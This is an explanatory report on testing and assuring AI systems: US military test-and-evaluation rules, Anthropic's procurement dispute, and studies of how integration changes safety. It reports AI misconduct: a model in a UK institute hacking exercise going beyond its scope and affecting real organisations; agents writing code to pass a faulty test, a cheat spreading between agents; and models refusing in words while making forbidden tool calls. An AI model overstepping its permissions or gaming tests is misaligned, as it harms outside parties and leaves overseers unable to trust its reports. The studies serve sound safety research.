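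Outside testers have already found behaviour that was unwelcome to developers. The UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The public can't buy the model in this configuration, and 43 runs of one exercise can't give a failure rate for ordinary work. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests. Still, the finding became public because an outside organisation ran the test and reported it.

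Independent evaluation solves only part of the retailer's problem, because outside evaluators mostly examine the same large risks as the developers, usually on models the developers have chosen to share. Anthropic also still runs most of its evaluations in-house. Mowshowitz makes a more modest request, which is to know what result on the biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. A developer could publish that number before running the test, without giving outsiders any access.

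## How the US military divides testing, and what changed with commercial AI models

The US military normally tests new equipment itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's claims. Before a new radar or missile reaches the troops, government engineers test it, and then a separate organisation tests it again with ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots operating it. In 2024 the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, issued rules that extend this system to AI. The rules don't cover language models, which the department has since bought from several companies and used in a war.

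### Five stages and who runs them

A new military system usually passes through five stages, which can overlap.

| Stage | Who runs it | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor test | The company that builds the system | Whether the product meets its specification |
| Developmental test | A government test team, working with the programme manager | Where the system's limits lie and what engineers still have to fix |
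| Operational test | An operational test agency, separate from the programme | Whether typical users can do their job with the system under realistic conditions |
| Training and fielding | The service that will use the system | Whether crews can operate and maintain it |
| Retest after change | The government test organisations, under criteria that the programme manager sets | Whether earlier results still hold |

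An operational test should resemble real use. For example, a radar crew might have to track aircraft at night, at the end of a long shift, while another unit jams the signal. US law bars the contractor's employees from the operational tests of major programmes unless they would do the same job in combat, so the crew has to work without help from the engineer who wrote the software.

The official called the milestone decision authority decides whether a programme moves to its next phase, and so can halt it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who answers to the Secretary of Defense, approves the operational test plans of programmes on an oversight list but can't cancel a programme. By law, a major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported the test results to the Secretary and to Congress. The report doesn't have to be favourable, so the department can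 still buy a system that did badly. Once a system is in service, commanders can restrict it or stop using it.

The testers are assigned to test the system and have access to it, while a separate decision authority has the power to act on the results. Both work for the organisation that will use the system, so the department as a whole can own a safety property.

### Testing during development

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams on the second stage. Its premise is that testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. If a pump works at 10 and at 20 degrees, an engineer can usually assume that it works at 15. An image recogniser may find a tank in two photographs and miss it in a third that looks almost the same. The recogniser's behaviour depends in complicated ways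 on its training data, its many parameters have no plain meaning, and its developers change it often. Test results therefore support fewer conclusions about untested cases.

The guidebook recommends that testers join a project while engineers are still training the model and help write testable requirements. It also recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes assume-guarantee contracts.

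Testers should also help to decide how units will use the system. Suppose a developmental team finds that an image recogniser performs poorly in snow. The engineers may not be able to fix this, but the team can recommend that units don't rely on the recogniser in winter. Commanders then receive the finding as an assumption of use, which a retailer rarely gets from a model developer. The guidebook is only advisory, and it leaves the testing of generative AI to later releases.

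### What operational testers of AI can ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the rules for the third stage. It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train a model on the first set, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers so that both sides measure the model the same way. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, so that developers cannot tune a model to it, even unintentionally. This set must share no examples with the other three, represent real operations and include inputs unlike anything in the training data.

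Test organisations also help the programme manager write contracts. They should seek access to the training data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, the training methods and the developer's computing environment, in enough detail to check the developer's results. The EU AI Act gives much less access to a company that builds on a general-purpose model.

The tests cover each model separately and then the complete system, including its hardware and its users. If engineers compress a model to fit on a smaller computer, testers have to consider how the compression affected it. They also have to try attacks, such as corrupting the model's data or feeding it inputs designed to cause errors.

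The Department of Defense's manual requires the operational test agency to check whether people notice a system's mistakes, a check that Anthropic's system card does not cover. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions its designers planned for, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. The military has reason to care about this, since Patriot missile batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The manual sets no pass mark, so each programme has to decide how many missed errors to accept.

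The last group of requirements covers systems already in use. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that might call for new tests, such as a new sensor, data source or enemy tactic. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger those tests. Test organisations also support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system and the ability to return to an earlier version. Together, these rules assign an owner to at least four of the retailer's eight properties: accuracy, stable behaviour after an update, users who notice errors, and the ability to stop or roll back.

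But the manual excludes generative AI, and therefore every language model the department buys. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The department wrote that it would update the manual when test procedures for these technologies matured, but it doesn't appear to have done so. A programme manager can still choose to apply the manual's methods to a language model.

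The operational test director's office, which would have to write the new procedures, has shrunk. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and by August 2026 it had not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, but Kane and Chaudhry make much of their case on military grounds, arguing that operators will stop using systems they don't trust.

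### Thirty days from release to use

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a new AI strategy that told the Department of War's Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads AI adoption across the department, to get the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). Vendors' ability to meet this schedule became a "primary procurement criterion". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid adoption, along with contracting and hiring rules. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

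The board can't waive the operational test that the law requires for a major weapon. But Manual 5000.101 is largely departmental policy, so the board could probably waive much of it even if the department extended the manual to language models. The statutory test also suits language models poorly, because its main checkpoint comes before full production, and a model that the department rents has no production run.

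Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks. The strategy is to learn about failures by putting AI in operators' hands and collecting their feedback within days, which amounts to replacing some testing before use with monitoring during use. This is reasonable for software that summarises meetings, because a user can correct a bad summary, but a strike on the wrong building is irreversible, and the people who approved it may not learn of the mistake for weeks.

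Much of the department's AI use is closer to the meeting summary. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes GenAI.mil, a platform launched in December 2025 to offer commercial models to the department's three million personnel. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on the platform at the end of August, after months of security testing. This one kind of check took longer than 30 days, even though the department wanted to move quickly. Security testing mainly protects the network and its data, so a product can pass it and still give wrong answers.

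### The dispute over usage limits

The January strategy also requires the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion's account of what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to drop the prohibitions. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

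The department's case came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research and engineering. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he thought raised the possibility that Anthropic would disable its software during a mission. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

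In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, two to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the department can't stay on an old version forever. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage. She did not think it applied to a contractor that states its restrictions openly and enforces them.

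In August a court in California had set aside a separate designation under a narrower law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case.

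Both sides have a serious argument about who should set the limits. A commander can't rely on a supplier that may object to the plan, and Anthropic is not an elected body. But a company that knows where its model is unreliable has good reason to keep it out of decisions to kill. Kane and Chaudhry find it problematic for a private company to decide such policy, but they also think the department weakens its claim to be the sole judge of proper use when it can't test the models adequately.

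The court's point about new versions matters most for testing. When a developer retrains a model to repair a weakness, the new version can also differ in behaviour that a tester has already measured. A customer that wants each new version within a month and worries about what the developer may have changed needs to test every version. The department responded mainly by adding suppliers. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May it expanded the list of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in people or equipment to evaluate them.

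### Claude in the Iran campaign

Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command had meanwhile used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

Department doctrine requires positive identification of a target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. One thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour. If a proper review of each took half an hour (an invented figure), the command would need 21 reviewers working at all times. A large headquarters could manage that, so the pace alone doesn't show that people stopped checking. An operational test could measure whether reviewers catch a plausible mistake at that pace, but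 Kane and Chaudhry found no evaluation record for the campaign.

The last public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These percentages don't apply to the strikes in Iran, because they measure object recognition, are two years old, and don't include the people who review a target before a strike. The evaluations do show that the military can compare a system with its own analysts.

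Several parties could have checked that the target list was right, but none clearly met all three conditions of ownership. Anthropic could test Claude, but it had no authority over targeting, and its dispute with the department suggests it had limited knowledge of how customers used the model. Palantir could test Claude and the platform together, but it also sells the platform. The operational test director is independent enough to run the tests, but the director's manual excludes generative AI and the office has about half its former staff. Commanders could stop using Claude at any time, but they apparently had no measured error rate to base that decision on.

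### What the June memorandum requires

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy on AI in national security, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that somebody can monitor what the system does and take corrective action.

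The memorandum also addresses the concern about continuity that the Anthropic dispute had raised. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company is able to disable or degrade a system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

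This rule gives the military more control over updates than almost any other customer has, since a unit should have a model that stays the same until an official approves a new one. But it can delay the fix for a serious flaw, because the developer needs approval before making a material repair. The approving official also needs test results comparing the old and new versions to make an informed decision.

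Kane and Chaudhry mainly object that the memorandum names no office to carry out assurance and directs no money to it, but the text only partly supports this. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The same three officials had to write a joint strategy for risk management and assurance, and a roadmap for computing resources should include a test range if Congress pays for it. The memorandum therefore assigns work to specific officials with deadlines, which fell in early October for the first two tasks. White House officials review the methods before any publication, so the government may already have procedures for language models that outsiders can't see.

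However, none of these officials is assigned to test a particular model before a particular unit uses it, or explicitly empowered to stop that unit if the model fails. The memorandum does make commanders and agency heads accountable, but in a passage about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties that doesn't mention wrong answers. The objection is therefore right about who conducts the tests but too broad about who prepares them. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day deadline to the memorandum, but the deadline comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum calls for frontier models "without delay".

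Some people who have done this work in government defend the memorandum. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the government depends on models it can't build and has to find other ways to trust them. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models if developers volunteered them. The new policy brings testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Nguyen thinks this policy requires both speed and safeguards, and he wants Congress to write both into law and fund independent evaluation.

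Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the memorandum's language suggests, though he doubts whether this administration will carry out the parts on accountability. It is hard to tell from a policy's text whether it will, but staffing and test records can help.

### How much testing fits into a month

Slow approval also has risks. Despite their criticism, Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the board removed should have gone long ago. Permission to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If a developer releases a model every three months, a unit that waits a year starts with a model four versions old. Its weaknesses may be public by then, and newer models often resist attacks such as prompt injection better.

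Kane and Chaudhry propose that officials give software provisional permission to run on a network and then monitor it continuously, since a security review of a fixed version soon goes out of date. They would keep a separate, independent evaluation of whether the model does what the vendor claims and how it fails. This division is sensible because it removes most of the delay from the security review, which already takes too long, and protects the independent evaluation, which hardly exists.

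Whether that evaluation fits into 30 days depends on how many tasks it has to cover. Suppose testers want 95% confidence that operators working with a new model make a serious error in fewer than 1% of cases. If *n* independent, representative cases produce no errors, they need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which holds from *n* = 299. With one error, they need about 473 cases. If each case takes an operator 20 minutes, 300 cases take 100 hours, which a small team can finish in a week.

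If eight vendors each release four models a year, running the same test on every model would take 3,200 hours a year, which is less than the work of two full-time people. Repeating that year of testing for each of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026 would take about 600 people, although many of those uses probably involve other kinds of AI. These figures leave out the hardest work, which is writing realistic cases and establishing the right answers. On these figures, a month seems long enough to test a new model on a few dangerous tasks if the cases already exist and somebody has the staff to run them.

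### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the department's safeguards. The department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the military services and agencies carry it out. A small Responsible AI Division inside that office was assigned to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring.

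*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the council coordinating this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still has no charter defining its members' duties. In April 2026 the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

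GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

| Question about the selected AI use | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Will anyone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
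| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |
| Has the organisation set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in its guidance? | 9 yes |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 yes |

Oversight bodies were more common than identified risks, which suggests that creating a committee is easier than working out what could go wrong. GAO cautions that the ten uses it selected don't represent all 378. Monitoring and risk assessment were already incomplete when the department began its fastest period of adoption. The new strategy can't have caused these gaps, because the survey ended in August 2025, five months before the strategy.

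Two of the written responses are relevant to what testers can examine. The Air Force complained about a lack of transparency in the data, algorithms and characteristics of its suppliers' proprietary models, and the Marine Corps reported that it couldn't use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified systems. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department accepted both recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open.

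Congress has tried to fill some of the gaps. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI across the department and a committee to assign accountability for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

### The government's own test equipment

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common system for testing AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes the project, MYSTIC DEPOT. The system should run government-defined tests on any vendor's model, across ordinary, classified and disconnected networks. It should send adversarial prompts automatically, simulate poor communications and make the tests hard for vendors to game.

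Testing should also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the government wants to know whether the team does better than either would alone. This comparison is close to the purpose of an operational test. It is also more useful than a model's average score, because a model that is right 90% of the time can still make a good analyst worse if the analyst accepts its errors.

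The request for proposals suggests that the government knows what it lacks, but it does not itself provide a working test. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, observe that the department has test guidelines but no active repository of benchmarks for military work. They searched a public archive of research papers and found that only about 2% of studies on benchmarks for language models concerned defence, mostly cyberattacks and biosecurity. Their search would miss classified work. They propose "uplift studies", in which staff do the same task with and without AI. They would also judge a model much as the military judges a junior staff officer, by whether it understands what the commander wants and copes with ambiguity.

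### What carries over when the buyer can't look inside

Manual 5000.101 assumes that a contract can give testers access to a model's training data and parameters. A contractor that builds an image recogniser for one military customer may agree to that. A frontier developer has less reason to agree, because it has other customers and its training data and parameters are among its most valuable secrets. Much of the older testing system is still useful to a buyer without that access.

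| Part of the older system | With a commercial model that the buyer can't inspect |
|---|---|
| Test data that the developer hasn't seen | Carries over if the tests run where the developer can't record them |
| Proof that no test case was in the training data | Lost, unless the contract opens the training data |
| Examination of parameters and training methods | Mostly lost |
| Trials with typical users under realistic conditions | Carries over |
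| Measuring whether users predict and catch errors | Carries over |
| Monitoring in use | Carries over for inputs, outputs and actions |
| Retest after a change | Carries over if the buyer knows about every change |
| Return to an earlier version | Depends on whether that version remains available |

Withheld test data now needs more care. If testers send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may keep a copy, and the questions would no longer be secret. The government can avoid this by running the model on a network it controls, which is one reason to want a test harness that works without an outside connection. It can also write new questions based on exercises held after the model was trained, so the questions can't have been in its training data.

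Testers can learn a lot about a model without inside access to it. Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions* mentions pilots in which the department's testers attacked language models used in health care and found more than 800 potential problems. The lack of access matters most when nobody can explain a failed test, or when testers want to know about situations they didn't try. Developers can partly make up for it by answering specific questions or by letting cleared government staff examine a model on the developer's premises.

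The department could bargain for such access, since it is a far larger customer than a shop. But to do so, its staff need to know what worked in earlier contracts. In a report on federal AI purchases, GAO found that the Department of Defense was among four agencies whose policies didn't require staff to collect such lessons, such as those about contract terms on data rights and testing.

The department also has eight vendors to choose from. If one model fails a test, a unit can switch to another and keep working, an option the retailer may lack. But the new model will make different mistakes from the ones its users have learned to expect, so the unit has to repeat the operational test and some of the training.

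## Experiments on whether a model's safety results survive integration

A retailer knows to test again when it replaces its model, but it may not realise that training the same model on old e-mails, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to a refund tool could also make the developer's test results out of date. Since 2023, researchers have made such changes one at a time and run the same safety test before and after each. Safety often gets worse, but in some experiments it stays the same or improves.

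### Further training on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) to teach it their style or field. Qi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and kept the system prompt the same so that only the training differed. Both models are now obsolete, but *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found the same effect in several families of open models.

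Later experiments more closely resemble what a real business would do. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, imagined a company adapting a small open model, Tiny Aya Global, for a support assistant in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained the model on 1,800 harmless examples, then sent it 291 harmful requests in each language. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the general models they were built from.

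| Model | Further training | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary instructions | Harmful answers | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Ordinary instructions | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Tiny Aya Global | Ordinary instructions in three languages | Answers in Korean that a filter flags | 5.2% | 17.9% | Nikkumbh and colleagues |
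| Tiny Aya Global | The same | Answers in English that a filter flags | 6.9% | 7.8% | Nikkumbh and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Medical data | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 | *JMedEthicBench* |
| Qwen3-32B | Medical data | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 | *JMedEthicBench* |

The change in English is too small to distinguish from chance, so a company that repeated its safety test only in English would have missed the problem. The rise was about as large when Nikkumbh and colleagues left the Korean examples out of the training, so those examples didn't cause it.

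Automatic filters can exaggerate how much safety a model loses in training. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, also found more unsafe answers after training, but the increase they found was only about 40% to 75% as large as the filter's. The filter also flagged more answers to harmless questions after training, so part of the increase it measured probably came from a change in style. One of the researchers also read several sets of answers and found no increase.

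The direction of the change varies by model. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, 2026) evaluated 357 versions of small models, most of which they had trained on harmless examples in one of nine languages. One Gemma model hardly changed after training in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language. The smallest Qwen model mostly became less compliant, possibly because the training had damaged it. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't reliably indicate which models had become less safe.

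*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the general models they were built on, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. UltraMedical's result suggests that medical training doesn't have to weaken refusals, but a hospital can't assume that its own supplier has avoided weakening them.

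Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses. *DataRx* (2026) compared two learning rates, which control how far each training step changes a model. A rate ten times higher made the loss of safety much larger in three models, but it also generally made them better at their task. Without a safety test, an engineer at the retailer would notice only the better task scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that even trivial changes in the set-up can shift the safety results, so one comparison before and after training may be misleading.

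Researchers disagree about why harmless training does this. One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of what the model has learned, which ordinary training overwrites. Nikkumbh and colleagues showed that the size of the change to the model doesn't explain the effect alone. When they altered the model at random by the same amount, the filter flagged hardly any more answers than before.

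As a partial repair, Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed a few dozen of the original model's refusals into the training data, five copies of each. This removed more of the rise seen in Korean than a more elaborate method that adjusts each training step, but the model then refused harmless requests more often. A shop's model could, for example, refuse to tell a customer whether two cleaning products are safe to mix.

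Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tunes a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the resulting damage. The laws and frameworks that cover refusal of dangerous requests mostly make the model's developer responsible for it, but the developer's results come from the version that existed before the retailer fine-tuned it.

### Instructions and personas

Rewriting a system prompt takes much less work than training, and it can make a model safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that telling a model to act as a "Safety Monitor" raised its refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, but that expert personas also reduced accuracy. Safety training can also persist when a model is given a role that conflicts with it. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play villains unconvincingly because their safety training interferes.

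Other roles weaken refusals. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tried 275 roles, each followed by a harmful request. Roles that moved the model's internal activity further from that of its usual assistant character tended to produce more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona at first complied with more harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. The difference in harmful compliance shrank over the conversation, so testing only the first reply would have overstated it for later replies.

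A polite shop assistant resembles the character that developers train and test, so the retailer's persona is probably a mild risk. Companion apps are a harder case because their users choose among thousands of characters. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a research version of such an app, with 500 popular characters running on GPT-4.1. For a week, 102 people chatted with characters of their choice, and for another week they stopped. The researchers collected 17,305 exchanges and measured the participants' symptoms of depression before, between and after the two weeks.

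The characters usually refused explicit sexual requests and hate speech, but they rarely refused violent requests and often added to the violence. When a participant asked the drug dealer Walter White whether he would rather die or go to prison, the character chose death. Deng and colleagues worry that the system can't reliably tell role-play from a real person's thoughts of suicide.

People with few psychological problems had the highest share of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 12% in three more vulnerable groups. Many flags were for violence, including imaginary battles, so flags are a poor measure of harm. In one vulnerable group, symptoms of depression fell during the week of use and rose again afterwards. That group had only ten members, and the study had no comparison group that used the model without a persona, so it can't show that the personas caused either change.

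Deng and colleagues argue that model developers should test many kinds of persona and disclose which ones fail, and that platforms should test the characters, memory settings and instructions they actually use. They object that developers now test only a few fixed roles, including a shopping assistant.

### Documents, tools and compression

Many assistants look up documents before they answer. Goh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, which found that adding this step could make a model less safe. A search can be unsafe if it opens a private record. In tests for *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), models sometimes requested a document before declining the user's request in words. Training on written refusals sometimes stopped the improper searches too. With other models the same training backfired, and two of them stopped searching even for harmless requests.

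Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over when the model has tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, health care, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools such as one for wire transfers. Fixed rules identified forbidden calls, for example one with an empty field for the approval number. Their main measure is

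(requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call with tools) ÷ (all requests refused in chat).

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat but made a forbidden call for about 150 (52%) of those it refused. Gupta and colleagues also varied the system prompt, adding either safety reminders or encouragement to use the tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call despite refusal in chat | With a neutral prompt | With safety reminders | With encouragement to use tools |
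|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders helped every model, Gemma the most. Command R's figures are low partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled. The versions for models with tools named particular tools to use, and this more direct wording may explain some of the difference.

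All five models are open, and some are small and old. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran a similar test in *Mind the GAP* on six models near the frontier at the start of 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Half of their requests described a goal without naming a tool. Across 17,420 runs, all six models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call, and this still happened 219 times when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised. Changing a few sentences of the prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. A deployer that adds "always call the relevant tools first" to make its assistant more thorough may therefore lose much of the safety that the developer measured.

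Cartagena and Teixeira also put a rule-based block between the models and the tools. It reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls as often as before. This is another reason to enforce the refund limit in the refund tool itself.

Compression is the change a retailer is least likely to think of as a safety decision. Engineers compress a model by storing each of its parameters with fewer bits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. The compressed copy differs slightly from the model the developer tested, so the original's safety results may not apply to it. A retailer that downloads a compressed copy can run the same safety test on both versions before relying on those results.

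### The same advice for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested whether the same answer is equally safe for different users. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile.

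Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

The difference arises because a judge who knows nothing about the user has to imagine an average one, who can usually cope with imperfect advice. For example, paying off a credit card as fast as possible suits someone with a steady salary, but it could leave someone on a low income without money for medicine.

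Users might mention such facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users only from 3 to almost 4. They also asked people what they would disclose and professionals what mattered most, and the two lists largely agreed. The remaining gap therefore exists mainly because five facts are much less than a full profile, not because users would mention the wrong ones.

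No human experts checked o3's ratings, and nobody acted on the advice, so the study measured o3's judgements of risk, not actual harm. The direction of the result is still plausible and was the same for all three models. A developer can test its model with invented profiles, but a bank or clinic that deploys the model knows much better who will ask it for advice.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

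Some deployers let several agents share their work, which creates a risk that doesn't exist when an agent works alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this risk with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

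When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat in a shared record that labelled it as accepted, 94% did. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Seeing one accepted cheat was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so a developer that tested only single agents would have reported a low rate that was accurate for those agents but not for agents that could see an accepted cheat.

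Rejecting cheats gave only limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission and learn a working method from any cheat, accepted or not. The cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

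In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings. When these agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

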